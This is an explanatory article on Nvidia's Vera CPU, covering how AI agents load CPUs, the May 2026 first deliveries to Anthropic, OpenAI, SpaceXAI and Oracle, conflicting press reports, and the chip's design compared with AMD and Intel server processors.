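# Nvidia's First Vera CPU Deliveries to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle, May 2026

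## What is Vera, and why do AI developers need CPUs?

Vera is a central processing unit (CPU) for data centres. It was designed by Nvidia, the American company best known for its graphics processing units (GPUs). Many of the largest AI models run on GPUs. Nvidia launched Vera, the successor to its Grace CPU, on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, California. Two months later, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck hand-delivered the first Vera systems to the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, to SpaceX's AI division, and to Oracle, which rents out computing power from its own data centres.

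CPUs are an old and ordinary kind of chip, and for some years many people thought they had little part to play in AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reinvents the CPU for the age of agentic AI* (2026). The way CPUs and GPUs divide the work helps explain why that view changed.

A CPU runs ordinary programs, such as operating systems, databases, web browsers and compilers. A server CPU has dozens of cores, small processors that each work through a program's instructions one after another. It handles branching code well, where the next step depends on the result of the last one. A GPU gives up much of that flexibility to perform the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. This suits large language models, because running one mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers.

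Even when a model only answers questions, the GPU needs a CPU. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CPU receives each request and splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model takes as input. The CPU also schedules the requests and sends the GPU instructions at least once for every token of the answer.

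### One coding task, step by step

Agents add a different and often heavier load. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the example in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles such a request, and Claude Code works in much the same way.

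The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the programmer's request. This is light work for a CPU. The prompt then goes to a server where GPUs run the model. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text that requests a command, in this case the one that runs the test suite.

A CPU, not the GPU, executes that command, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty code away from everything else. Some tests fail, so the software adds the error messages to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model's next output is a request to search for the relevant source files, which the CPU carries out. In further rounds, the CPU reads and edits those files and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the programmer and no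 further tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

In a technical post about Vera, Nvidia illustrates the same division of labour with a much smaller job, compiling and running a program that prints "Hello, world!". The GPU generates the text of the command, the CPU compiles and runs the program, and the GPU uses the printed result as input when it generates more text.

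Whose CPU does this work depends on where the agent runs. Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that Bolin describes, executes commands on the user's computer, so much of the tool work happens outside data centres. Claude Code can also run that way, but in what Anthropic calls a cloud session, it works in an isolated virtual machine that Anthropic manages by default, and the user can close their laptop while it runs. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, runs in the cloud by default, with both the agent loop and code execution on Anthropic's servers. As more agents run in the cloud, more CPU work shifts from users to developers. Developers also need sandboxes for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to scored results.

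### The harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. In its glossary, Anthropic defines Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness gives the model access to files, runs commands, checks permissions and chains the steps together.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, based his case for CPUs on this idea during Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* on 20 May 2026 (the company's financial year runs ahead of the calendar). Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, had asked whether agents' demand for CPUs was additional or would take work away from GPUs. Huang replied that Claude Code is essentially a harness around Anthropic's Opus model, and Codex a harness around OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The harness runs on CPUs, as do tools such as browsers and compilers. "All of the thinking happens on GPUs," Huang said, while essentially all of the orchestration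 (starting, ordering and connecting the steps) runs on CPUs. When an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a job, each sub-agent needs both.

Huang told Arya that demand for CPUs and GPUs grows together. That is plausible and matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own products. But the boundary between CPU and GPU work is less fixed than the slogan suggests. Huang also said that the simulators agents use can run on either chip, and that Nvidia was working with Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip-design software, to move more tools onto GPUs. Huang, whose company sells both chips, forecast in round numbers that there would one day be billions of agents, each using the equivalent of a personal computer, compared with a few hundred thousand at the time.

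### How a slow CPU leaves GPUs idle

The steps of an agent's loop happen in sequence. A tool call has to finish before the next run of the model can use its result, a point on which Nvidia rests much of its argument for fast cores. In another post on Vera, Nvidia appeals to Amdahl's law, a long-standing rule about the limits of speeding up only one part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

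1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, 60 on the GPU and 40 on the CPU. A GPU twice as fast would cut the total to 70 seconds and raise the CPU's share of the time from 40 to 57 per cent. Even an infinitely fast GPU would leave 40 seconds. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, saw a similar shift when they ran a coding agent on two real systems. Tools took up a larger share of the time on the system with the stronger GPU. (Some of these researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.) The gain from a faster CPU is also limited. One that was 50 per cent faster would shorten the hypothetical task from 100 seconds to about 87.

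GPUs in a data centre serve many requests at once, so while one agent waits for its tests, another can use the hardware. The GPUs run short of work when the CPUs as a group fall behind and too few requests come back. Raj and colleagues found that work on the CPU side often stops scaling early as the load grows, which can lower GPU use.

GPUs can also sit idle while the model is running. Large models are spread across several GPUs, which must often exchange partial results, and none can continue until all have caught up. If the CPU is late sending instructions to one GPU out of eight, the other seven wait. Splitting text into tokens competes for the same CPU cores, and agents add to this work because the harness resubmits the whole conversation at every turn. The GPU can reuse nearly all of its earlier computation, but in the widely used serving programs that Chung and colleagues examined,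 the CPU has to split the entire text again.

The tests measured the effect on servers with four or eight Nvidia GPUs, starting with one more CPU core than GPUs and adding cores in stages. With ample cores, the wait for the first token of an answer was 1.47 to 7.11 times shorter. Some configurations with too few cores failed to answer within the 200-second limit.

This is good evidence that too little CPU capacity wastes expensive GPUs, but weaker evidence that anyone needs a new kind of CPU. Chung and colleagues used Intel processors, varied the number of cores rather than their speed, and recommended adding more cores, since a CPU core costs orders of magnitude less than a GPU.

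Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested the effect of CPU speed in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They replayed recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop chip and raised the clock rate of its main cores from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. The CPU's part of the median task became only 1.154 times faster with one agent and 1.341 times faster with eight. The larger gain under the heavier load gives Nvidia's argument some support, because a data-centre CPU may serve far more than eight agents, but a desktop test cannot establish how large the gain would be there.

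### Why Nvidia calls Vera its "first custom CPU"

At the March launch, Nvidia (2026) presented Vera as a processor built specifically for agents and reinforcement learning, and advertised it as 50 per cent faster than traditional CPUs and twice as efficient. The company said the chip was in full production and that its partners would sell systems from the second half of the year. The machines Buck delivered in May therefore arrived before the planned general release.

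When Nvidia publicised those deliveries, it described Vera as its "first custom CPU". Grace was also an Nvidia CPU, but Nvidia built it around Neoverse V2 cores from Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to other firms. Nvidia's own contribution to Grace included the network that connects the cores. For Vera, Nvidia designed the core too, and named it Olympus.

Nvidia's technical post more carefully describes Olympus as the company's first fully custom core for a data-centre CPU. The qualification matters because Nvidia had designed CPU cores before. In 2014 it launched a two-core processor, codenamed Denver, which went into mobile devices.

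Vera's cores, the circuits that carry out commands, are custom, but they still use Arm's instruction set. An instruction set is the set of basic commands that a chip understands, so software written for other Arm servers can run on Vera. Most Intel and AMD server chips use a different one, x86. The Next Web's *NVIDIA names Anthropic and OpenAI among first users of its Vera chip* reported that Nvidia was positioning Vera as a redesign from the ground up. That is fair for the core, but the connecting network is a second generation of the one in Grace.

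### Standalone and host CPUs

Nvidia sells Vera for two main roles, as a host CPU and as a standalone CPU. A host CPU sits in the same machine as the GPUs, supplies them with data and controls them. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized system, uses 36 Vera CPUs as hosts for 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. A standalone CPU runs in a separate server without Nvidia GPUs and exchanges data with GPU machines over a network.

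The roles roughly match the two ways GPUs end up idle. The host CPU prepares text and issues instructions while the model runs. Standalone servers can run the compilers, browsers, databases and sandboxes that agents use between runs of the model. A host CPU could run these tools too, but that would leave fewer cores to keep its own GPUs supplied. On the May call, Huang also listed two more specialised uses, storage and security, in which Nvidia combines Vera with a networking chip and additional software.

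The distinction affects how to read Nvidia's sales figures. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors on the same call that Nvidia could foresee nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" that year. Arya asked whether that included the Veras inside Vera Rubin systems, and Huang answered that it covered only standalone CPUs. His answer does not quite agree with Kress's word "total", and the difference is large because Huang expected to sell millions of Rubins, with one Vera for every two.

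Kress also said that Vera opened up a $200 billion market that Nvidia had never addressed, but standalone CPUs were not new to the company. Nvidia's *Grace Performance Tuning Guide* describes Grace processors for servers with one or two CPUs, intended for uses such as cloud computing and storage, as well as the version that Nvidia paired with its GPUs.

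## What did Nvidia deliver in May 2026, and how did Elon Musk react?

On Friday 15 May 2026, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, delivered Vera systems to Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco and to SpaceX's AI division in Palo Alto, California. On Monday 18 May, he took one to Oracle in Santa Clara, and Nvidia announced all four deliveries the same day.

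Most of the detail comes from a single blog post, *Delivering Vera* by Ian Finder, who leads Nvidia's data-centre CPU business. The tour began at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco's SoMa district, where James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, met Buck in a conference room. Buck had brought a bare Vera motherboard, the circuit board that holds the processor, and used it to explain how the server worked.

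Buck handed over the server on an open-air balcony at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, thanked him for bringing it. Buck then took a screwdriver from his pocket and removed the lid to show the parts inside.

The last stop that day was Palo Alto, where Nvidia's team showed Elon Musk the inside of the system. Musk listened, then asked about the cores, the memory layout and the cooling. Nvidia (2026) did not publish his exact questions or the answers.

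Oracle received its system at its AI Customer Excellence Center, where customers try out AI workloads. Karan Batta, who leads product management at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), and Gary Miller, Oracle's chief customer and partner success officer, inspected the unboxed machine with their colleagues. Buck said demand for CPUs was rising so fast because a model often has to write Python code to arrive at an answer.

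News reports relied on Nvidia for both their descriptions of these scenes and the photographs. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the deliveries happened, because Bradbury, Batta and Miller all supplied comments for Nvidia's post, and Musk replied to Nvidia in public. OpenAI was the exception and had not provided a quotation, according to Tarre (2026) in *Nvidia delivers first Vera CPUs to Anthropic & OpenAI*.

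### How Nvidia later rewrote its post

Nvidia published its account on 18 May and rewrote it on 27 August, after Buck delivered a Vera server to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. An editor's note gives both dates but does not list the changes, which include much more than an added paragraph about AWS.

Nvidia's product page for a larger Vera system still shows the original headline, "Vera Arrives: NVIDIA's First CPU Built for Agents Lands at Top AI Labs". The new headline ends with "Is Shipping Now". The August version opens with AWS, then covers the May deliveries in reverse order, from Oracle to Anthropic, without naming the days of the week. Its main speed claim is "up to 1.8x", whereas in May Tarre and other reporters gave Nvidia's figure as 50 per cent faster per core under full load.

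The August text could easily mislead readers about the situation in May, because it describes Oracle as the first cloud provider "to deploy Vera at hyperscale". That sounds as if Oracle already had large numbers of the chips in service, but Tarre's report of 19 May mentions only a plan to deploy them.

Tarre's report quotes Bradbury, Batta and Miller in the same words as the later text and lists the same three subjects for Musk's questions, so those parts date from May. Tarre does not mention the motherboard, the balcony or the screwdriver. Nvidia may well have described them in May too, since a news report would tend to leave out such details, but the evidence for them here comes from the later text.

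### May or June?

The tour began on Friday 15 May and ended at Oracle on Monday 18 May, according to CiberCuba's *NVIDIA thanks SpaceX and Elon Musk for testing its new Vera CPU* (2026). Two other articles give the same days of the week without the dates: Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Hand-Delivers First Vera CPUs to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle*, on the hardware site Wccftech, and *Why OpenAI, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI are testing NVIDIA's new Vera CPU* (2026), on the Indian news site ThePrint.

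These three accounts probably share a source, most likely the original version of Nvidia's post, so they don't confirm the dates independently. If so, the dates are at least first-hand. Mujtaba's article opens by saying loosely that Buck made all four deliveries "today", but its more specific account further down puts three on Friday and one on Monday.

Two months later, news reports began to date the first Vera deliveries to June instead of May. On 22 July, International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils Vera AI CPU, Taking Aim at AMD And Intel* (2026) attributed the June date to Nvidia. An article by 郑 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*, did the same. Outlook Respawn's *Nvidia Takes on AMD and Intel With Vera AI Server CPU* (2026) also gave June, citing Nvidia representatives. All three listed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as the recipients.

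Buck's tour cannot have taken place in June, because journalists were already writing about it on 18 and 19 May. Nvidia also announced that the first Vera CPUs had reached the four partners on a web page that still advertised Jensen Huang's 1 June keynote as upcoming, which also suggests an earlier date.

The source of the June date is less clear. International Business Times linked to a post that Nvidia published on 21 July, but that post gives no date for the deliveries. Somebody may have confused the date of the deliveries with the date of Huang's keynote at Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei. The Next Web reported at the time that Huang named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle in the keynote as among Vera's first big users. *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, The Next Web's story about Buck's July briefing for reporters at Nvidia's headquarters, also mentioned the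 keynote.

Nvidia may also have sent the same companies more hardware in June. The International Business Times article refers to Vera processors, but the summary the site supplies to search engines refers to "Vera Rubin processors". A separate June shipment would explain the date, but it would not have been the first delivery of Vera.

### What Buck handed over

Nvidia delivered servers. Its post uses that word for the deliveries to Anthropic and OpenAI, and "system" for those to SpaceX and Oracle. TweakTown's *NVIDIA hand-delivers the first Vera CPU systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI* specified that these were standalone Vera CPUs.

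Mujtaba wrote instead that Buck had delivered a "rack" at each stop, which would have been far larger. A rack is a full cabinet of computers, and Nvidia's Vera CPU Rack holds up to 256 of the processors and needs liquid cooling. Buck is unlikely to have presented one on an office balcony and opened it with a pocket screwdriver. The only rack in Nvidia's account of the tour is one full of GPUs, which was already running customers' workloads in the background at Oracle.

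Other descriptions also made the deliveries sound bigger than the evidence supports. BeInCrypto's *Elon Musk Cheers NVIDIA's Vera Launch After SpaceX Gets First Units* referred to "early Vera silicon", which could mean any number of chips. The South Korean site Digital Today, which based its story on BeInCrypto's, wrote that Nvidia had supplied "initial volumes" to SpaceX. Nvidia's post describes one machine at each stop. It gives neither a total nor the number of CPUs in each machine.

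Nvidia did not disclose a price or a contract, and it is unclear from its post whether the four companies bought the servers, borrowed them or received them as gifts. Two months later, Outlook Respawn reported that Nvidia had still not published pricing for Vera, and cited an estimate of roughly $5,000 per chip from the investment research firm Wolfe Research. Nvidia offers Vera in configurations with one or two processors. If each server had two, its CPUs would have been worth about $10,000 on that estimate, excluding memory and other parts. That is a small sum for companies that buy data-centre hardware on the scale of these four, so the value of the deliveries lay in early access and publicity.

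The four companies had the chip several months early, since Nvidia announced at Computex that general sales would begin in the fall.

Nvidia called these the first Vera CPUs, but some customers very probably had the chip three months before Buck's tour. In February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had shipped its first samples of Vera Rubin, the combined CPU and GPU platform, that week. Tom's Hardware expected different partners to receive different parts of the platform, so some samples may not have included a Vera. Mujtaba took Nvidia's description to mean that the chip had never before left its laboratories, which is almost certainly wrong. In May, Nvidia delivered Vera in a server of its own for the first time.

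### SpaceX, xAI and SpaceXAI

Reports of the Palo Alto delivery refer to a single recipient as either SpaceX or SpaceXAI, and some also mention xAI. Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023. SpaceX acquired it for shares earlier in 2026, according to *SpaceX IPO Frenzy Gets Fresh AI Fuel* (Sri, 2026), an article for the investors' social network Stocktwits. SpaceX runs the combined AI business under the brand SpaceXAI.

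Nvidia added to the confusion by using two of the names. It used SpaceXAI, the name of the division, in its blog post, but tagged the account of the parent company, SpaceX, in its announcement on X.

The Vera server that Nvidia delivered to SpaceX went to SpaceXAI, the division that had been xAI. Nvidia wrote in its post that SpaceXAI was evaluating Vera for AI training, and BeInCrypto reported that the division ran Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the Memphis supercomputers that xAI had built. CiberCuba, a Cuban news site, mistakenly treated SpaceX and xAI as separate customers, writing that Nvidia had delivered Vera to SpaceX "rather than to xAI" and inferring that the aerospace company had become a pioneer in using the chip.

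### "Vera nice, Vera nice …"

Nvidia announced the deliveries on X on 18 May. It also posted a message thanking SpaceX and Musk, writing, "Excited for you to try out the NVIDIA Vera CPU." Musk reposted Nvidia's announcement with the words "Vera nice, Vera nice …".

The joke is a pun on "very nice". CiberCuba explained it as an Italian expression meaning "very good", but *vera* is the Italian for "true", and the pun only needs English. (Nvidia named the Vera Rubin platform after an American astronomer.)

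Reports differ on small points about the exchange. Sri and BeInCrypto attributed the thank-you message to Nvidia's AI Infrastructure account. CiberCuba attributed it to the company's main account and quoted a separate message from the AI Infrastructure account that also thanked Musk. CiberCuba dated Musk's reply to Tuesday 19 May, but Sri quoted it in an article published at 11:16 p.m. Eastern time on Monday. It was Tuesday in Europe by then, which may explain the difference.

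Musk's post did not commit SpaceX to anything or mention an order, a test result or a plan to use the chip. Nvidia was just as tentative, writing on X about trying Vera out and in its blog post about evaluating it. Musk had seen the machine three days earlier and asked sensible questions about it, but there is no sign that his joke was based on any measurement of its performance.

Musk also had reasons to be friendly to Nvidia regardless of Vera's merits. Sri noted that Musk had said in March that SpaceX and Tesla would keep ordering Nvidia chips "at scale". Nvidia had also invested in xAI as part of a $20 billion funding round earlier in the year. Because SpaceX bought xAI with shares, Nvidia presumably became a part-owner of SpaceX, the customer whose reaction it was publicising.

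Several outlets nevertheless treated the post as a verdict on the chip. Sri called it an "endorsement" and linked it to SpaceX's plans to go public. SpaceX was reportedly aiming to list on the Nasdaq in June at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, and Sri wrote that Musk's words were adding "fresh fuel" to its AI ambitions. The article's headline also described Musk as cheering Vera "For Training Smarter AI Models". That blurs the roles of CPUs and GPUs, since GPUs do the heavy arithmetic of training.

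BeInCrypto described the post as "quick public backing" and introduced SpaceX as one of the first customers to "deploy" Vera, although the same article called the post "light praise" and said SpaceX was still testing the chip. Digital Today went further, citing Musk's four words as evidence that "market reaction was also swift". ThePrint was more accurate, using "testing" in its headline and presenting the pun as an example of Musk's humour.

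BeInCrypto and Digital Today both added that Vera's prospects depended on how soon customers such as SpaceX moved from testing to full production. SpaceXAI moved closer to full production on 24 August, when it committed to using the chip but disclosed no quantity or value, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*.

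## How does Vera differ from other server CPUs?

A Vera chip has 88 cores, while AMD's largest server CPU has 256 and Intel's has 288. Nvidia made each core bigger and supplied it with data faster. Most public information about the design comes from Nvidia's technical posts of March and July 2026, a white paper, and an August talk at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design.

### A wide core

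A core's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle (IPC) multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia argues that x86 chips often rely on a high clock rate, but that agents need a higher IPC because their programs branch unpredictably and often wait for memory. Adiletta and colleagues got only a small gain from a higher clock rate, which fits this argument, since a core that spends much of its time waiting would benefit little. But programs also wait for disks and networks, and a better core does not shorten those waits.

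An Olympus core can decode ten instructions per cycle, but keeping such a wide core busy is difficult. The Python interpreter, for example, reads one step of a script, jumps to the code that handles that kind of step, and repeats. Waiting to find out where each jump leads would waste time, so a modern core guesses and starts on the most likely instructions. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work. Olympus has a neural branch predictor, a circuit that learns patterns in a program's earlier jumps, and can process two jumps per cycle.

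A core can also wait a long time for data from memory. Like other fast cores, Olympus works on later instructions while an earlier one waits. It also has a less common feature, a graph prefetcher. A prefetcher is a circuit that fetches data before the program requests it. The graph prefetcher helps when a program has to look up one item to find the address of another, as often happens when an agent searches an index or traces the links between source files. An ordinary prefetcher cannot work out the second address until the first lookup finishes. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, which reproduces much of the white paper, Olympus learns how the two lookups are related and fetches the second item early.

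ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU*, an independent analysis of the white paper, identifies no similar prefetcher from AMD or Intel. Apart from the prefetcher, it describes Olympus as very large but fairly conventional. Olympus's instruction cache, which stores code inside the core, holds 64 KB, twice the size of the one in AMD's Zen 5. That should help with interpreters and compilers, which are big programs. Nvidia has not published the size of the reorder buffer, which limits how far ahead the core can look for useful work.

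### Two tasks on one core

Each Olympus core can run two tasks, or threads, at once, which gives the chip 176 threads. AMD's server cores also run two threads each, using ordinary simultaneous multithreading, in which both threads share the same circuits and each uses whatever the other leaves free. This makes good use of the core, but one busy thread can slow the other. If one agent starts a large compilation, another agent's quick file search on the same core may take longer than usual.

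Nvidia's version of multithreading, called Spatial Multithreading, gives each thread its own part of the core. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the split is static, so the threads do not compete for the same circuits. The core's execution units are easy to divide because they come in multiples of two. An agent's main program can run on one thread while the other handles logging, timers and network traffic, or two sandboxes can share the core.

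In its March post, Nvidia contrasted this with "time-shared resources and frequent context switching" in traditional multithreading. That is misleading because ordinary simultaneous multithreading also runs both threads at the same time. The July post explains the difference more accurately, saying that threads interfere with each other when they share circuits.

Splitting a core's circuits between two threads in fixed shares wastes capacity if one thread cannot use circuits the other leaves idle. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether Olympus threads can do this. But operators can choose at runtime between running faster threads and running more of them.

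iXBT's *Nvidia меняет приоритеты и возвращает ставку на мощность одного ядра* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers said in an interview that Spatial Multithreading can raise performance by 20 per cent. If two equal threads together do 1.2 times the work of one, each runs at about 60 per cent of full speed. At that rate, Vera's 176 threads would do about as much work as 106 cores running one thread each.

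### Memory bandwidth per core

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory type common in phones and laptops, while most server CPUs use DDR5. Manufacturers normally solder LPDDR5X in place, but Nvidia puts it on small removable modules so that technicians can replace faulty ones. Eight modules hold up to 1.5 TB, or about 17 GB per core.

Vera has eight memory controllers, each 128 bits wide. Together they move 128 bytes at a time, up to 9.6 billion times a second, for a peak memory bandwidth of about 1.23 TB/s, which Nvidia rounds to 1.2 TB/s. Divided among 88 cores, the unrounded total is about 14 GB/s per core, which matches Nvidia's figure. Nvidia also gives a figure of 12.7 GB/s per core, which is about what each core gets if the chip sustains 90 per cent of its peak bandwidth, as Nvidia says it does.

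Nvidia compared Vera's speed with that of AMD's EPYC 9755, a 128-core chip from the generation codenamed Turin. The EPYC has 12 memory channels, each eight bytes wide, and Nvidia fitted modules that make 6.4 billion transfers a second. That gives 614 GB/s of memory bandwidth, or 4.8 GB/s per core. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* included Intel's Xeon 6980P, which also has 128 cores but used faster memory, at 8.8 billion transfers a second. The same calculation gives 845 GB/s, or 6.6 GB/s per core.

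Vera has about twice the Intel chip's bandwidth per core, but only 1.4 times its total bandwidth. The rest of the per-core advantage comes from Vera having fewer cores.

AMD launched its newer generation, Venice, in July 2026, with systems due from the fourth quarter. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives its total bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s, a third more than Vera's. Per core, the 256-core version has less than half of Vera's bandwidth, while the 96-core version has more. The table's total for Nvidia's older Grace comes from TechSpot.

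| Chip | Cores | Peak memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 546 | 7.6 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1,200 | 13.6 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 128 | 614 | 4.8 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 845 | 6.6 |
| AMD Venice, 96 cores | 96 | 1,600 | 16.7 |
| AMD Venice, 256 cores | 256 | 1,600 | 6.3 |

How much Vera's memory bandwidth helps depends on what the agent is doing. A query that scans a large database can use all of it, while a short script whose data fits in the core's cache rarely accesses main memory.

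LPDDR5X also saves power. Nvidia estimates that a full set of Vera memory uses 30 to 40 watts, compared with well over 100 watts in many high-capacity servers and above 200 watts in some systems with MRDIMMs, the faster modules that Venice needs to reach 1.6 TB/s. The figures for competitors' hardware are Nvidia's own estimates, but LPDDR memory is designed mainly to save power.

### All the cores on one piece of silicon

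Large server CPUs usually combine several pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. AMD and Intel divide their cores among several dies, up to a dozen in AMD's case. Vera has six dies, but all 88 cores are on one of them. The other five connect the cores to memory and other devices.

An on-chip network, the Scalable Coherency Fabric, links the cores to one another, to the memory controllers and to a shared 164 MB cache. According to ServeTheHome, the network has four quadrants, each with 22 cores and 41 MB of the cache. It can carry 3.4 TB/s, about 2.8 times as much as the memory can supply, so it is unlikely to delay data on its way to the cores.

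Nvidia's main argument for this layout is that it makes performance more predictable. When cores are on different dies, a program can slow down if its data is near a distant core, so engineers may have to plan where each program runs. Nvidia says a large two-socket x86 server can have up to 32 separate memory regions for software to manage. A two-socket Vera server has two, one for each CPU.

Nvidia also says that, to an application, every core is effectively the same distance from the other cores, the memory and the network. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's own measurements largely support this for traffic between cores. Most pairs of cores could exchange data within about 40 nanoseconds, and only about six pairs took more than 80. But some cores are further than others from the connections to GPUs and other devices. ServeTheHome also noted that uniform delays are easier to achieve with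 88 cores than with 128 or more.

The benefit of fast communication between cores probably varies for agents. Threads of one database work on the same tables and constantly exchange data, but sandboxes belonging to different users share very little, so they would gain more from quick access to the cache and memory.

Keeping the cores on one die also limits their number, because chip-making equipment can only print a die up to a certain size. Nvidia had already moved the memory and device connections onto separate dies because the whole design would not fit on one. AMD can add cores by adding dies. Nvidia's engineers have not ruled out doing the same, and said the layout would depend on the task and the market.

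### The link to the GPUs

NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's link between chips, connects Vera to Rubin GPUs at up to 1.8 TB/s in total, or 900 GB/s in each direction. PCIe, the standard connection for graphics cards and other devices, carries about 128 GB/s in each direction in its sixth generation over the usual 16 lanes. Nvidia bases its claim that its link is seven times as fast on this comparison.

The link is also coherent, meaning the CPU and GPU can use each other's memory without software having to keep separate copies up to date. This is useful when an agent pauses for a tool call. The intermediate results for the agent's conversation, called the KV cache, take up scarce GPU memory. The system can move them to the CPU's memory and bring them back when the tool finishes. At full speed, moving 9 GB would take 10 milliseconds over NVLink-C2C and about 70 over PCIe.

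Such transfers also use the CPU's memory bandwidth. At 900 GB/s, they would take up three-quarters of Vera's 1.2 TB/s and leave less for programs running on the CPU.

Some Vera CPUs lack this link to a GPU. In the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller GPU system, Vera connects to the GPUs through PCIe. In a two-socket CPU server, NVLink-C2C connects the two Veras to each other. The fast GPU link therefore makes no difference to tool calls that run on standalone servers.

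### The forms Nvidia sells and Huang's four uses

In May, Huang listed four uses for Vera: the host and standalone roles, storage and security. According to Nvidia's transcript of the call, the storage and security systems both add a ConnectX-9 networking chip. The storage systems also run Nvidia's storage software, and the security systems run software that isolates customers' workloads and keeps data encrypted while programs use it.

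The same processor comes in several kinds of machine.

| Form | Vera CPUs | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Vera CPU Rack, liquid-cooled | Up to 256 | Standalone, for large numbers of sandboxes |
| One- or two-socket server, including air-cooled versions | 1 or 2 | Standalone, for ordinary data centres |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, liquid-cooled rack | 36, with 72 Rubin GPUs | Host |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | Hosts for 8 Rubin GPUs | Host |
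| Vera BlueField-4 STX | Varies with the system | Storage |

A two-socket Vera server has 176 cores and up to 3 TB of memory. Nvidia (2026) announced at the end of May that this server would come with air cooling, which matters to companies whose buildings have no liquid cooling. In December it added the Vera RTX Pro, a line of GPU servers for businesses, due in the first half of 2027.

The liquid-cooled rack, at the other end of the range, has 256 CPUs with 88 cores each, for a total of 22,528. At the March launch, Nvidia said the rack could sustain "more than 22,500" CPU environments at once, or one per core. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Moving Deeper Into Intel, AMD Territory* reported the same core count for Supermicro's version of the rack, with 45,056 threads and up to 22,500 sandboxes.

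The number of environments is thus a count of cores, and a poor guide to how many agents a rack can serve. Sandboxes sit idle while the model runs, so an operator could put several on each core, but a sandbox that compiles a large program might need several cores. Nvidia's engineers said some infrastructure providers already run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes for a single customer. At one per core, 200,000 sandboxes would fill about nine racks.

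The CPUs are liquid-cooled because together they use so much power. Operators can set each Vera's power limit between 250 and 450 watts, so 256 of them use between 64 and 115 kilowatts, not counting memory and networking.

### Why Nvidia chose fewer, faster cores

Huang told analysts in May that earlier server CPUs had many cores because cloud companies rented them out individually and cared about the cost per core. But "agents don't rent cores", he said, and their users want the work finished quickly. He argued that AI companies should instead measure tokens per dollar, the amount of model output they get for their money.

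Suppose a data centre spends $100 million on GPUs and $10 million on CPUs. CPUs that cost 50 per cent more would raise the total by $5 million, or about 4.5 per cent. They would be worth buying, despite the much higher price per core, if they cut GPU idle time enough to raise token output by more than 4.5 per cent.

This is a good reason not to skimp on CPUs, but it does not show that the cores should be fast. The data centre could spend the same $5 million on 50 per cent more ordinary cores, which is the kind of remedy Chung and colleagues recommended.

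Fast cores have a clearer advantage when a task cannot be divided. A single-threaded test that takes 60 seconds takes 40 on a core that is 50 per cent faster, whereas extra cores do not shorten it. Nvidia gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which developers often run thousands of attempts at once and update the model on a tight schedule. Results that arrive too late cannot influence the next update, and the GPU time used to produce them is wasted. Faster cores help by shortening the slowest tasks, which are the most likely to miss the update.

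Nvidia has marketed Vera as a CPU built for agents, and AMD has criticised such claims. In *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*, Roach (2026) reported that Nvidia's CPU head responded by crediting the design to first principles and "product intuition". This explanation is more believable than the marketing, since companies plan processors years ahead. Strong cores and fast memory help many kinds of software, and Nvidia seems to have been well placed when agents became popular.

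### The case for many cores

In its July presentation, AMD (2026) recommended high-frequency cores for CPUs that host GPUs, but as many capable cores per watt as possible for servers that run sandboxes. AMD and Nvidia therefore largely agree about host CPUs and disagree mainly about standalone CPUs, the type that Buck delivered in May.

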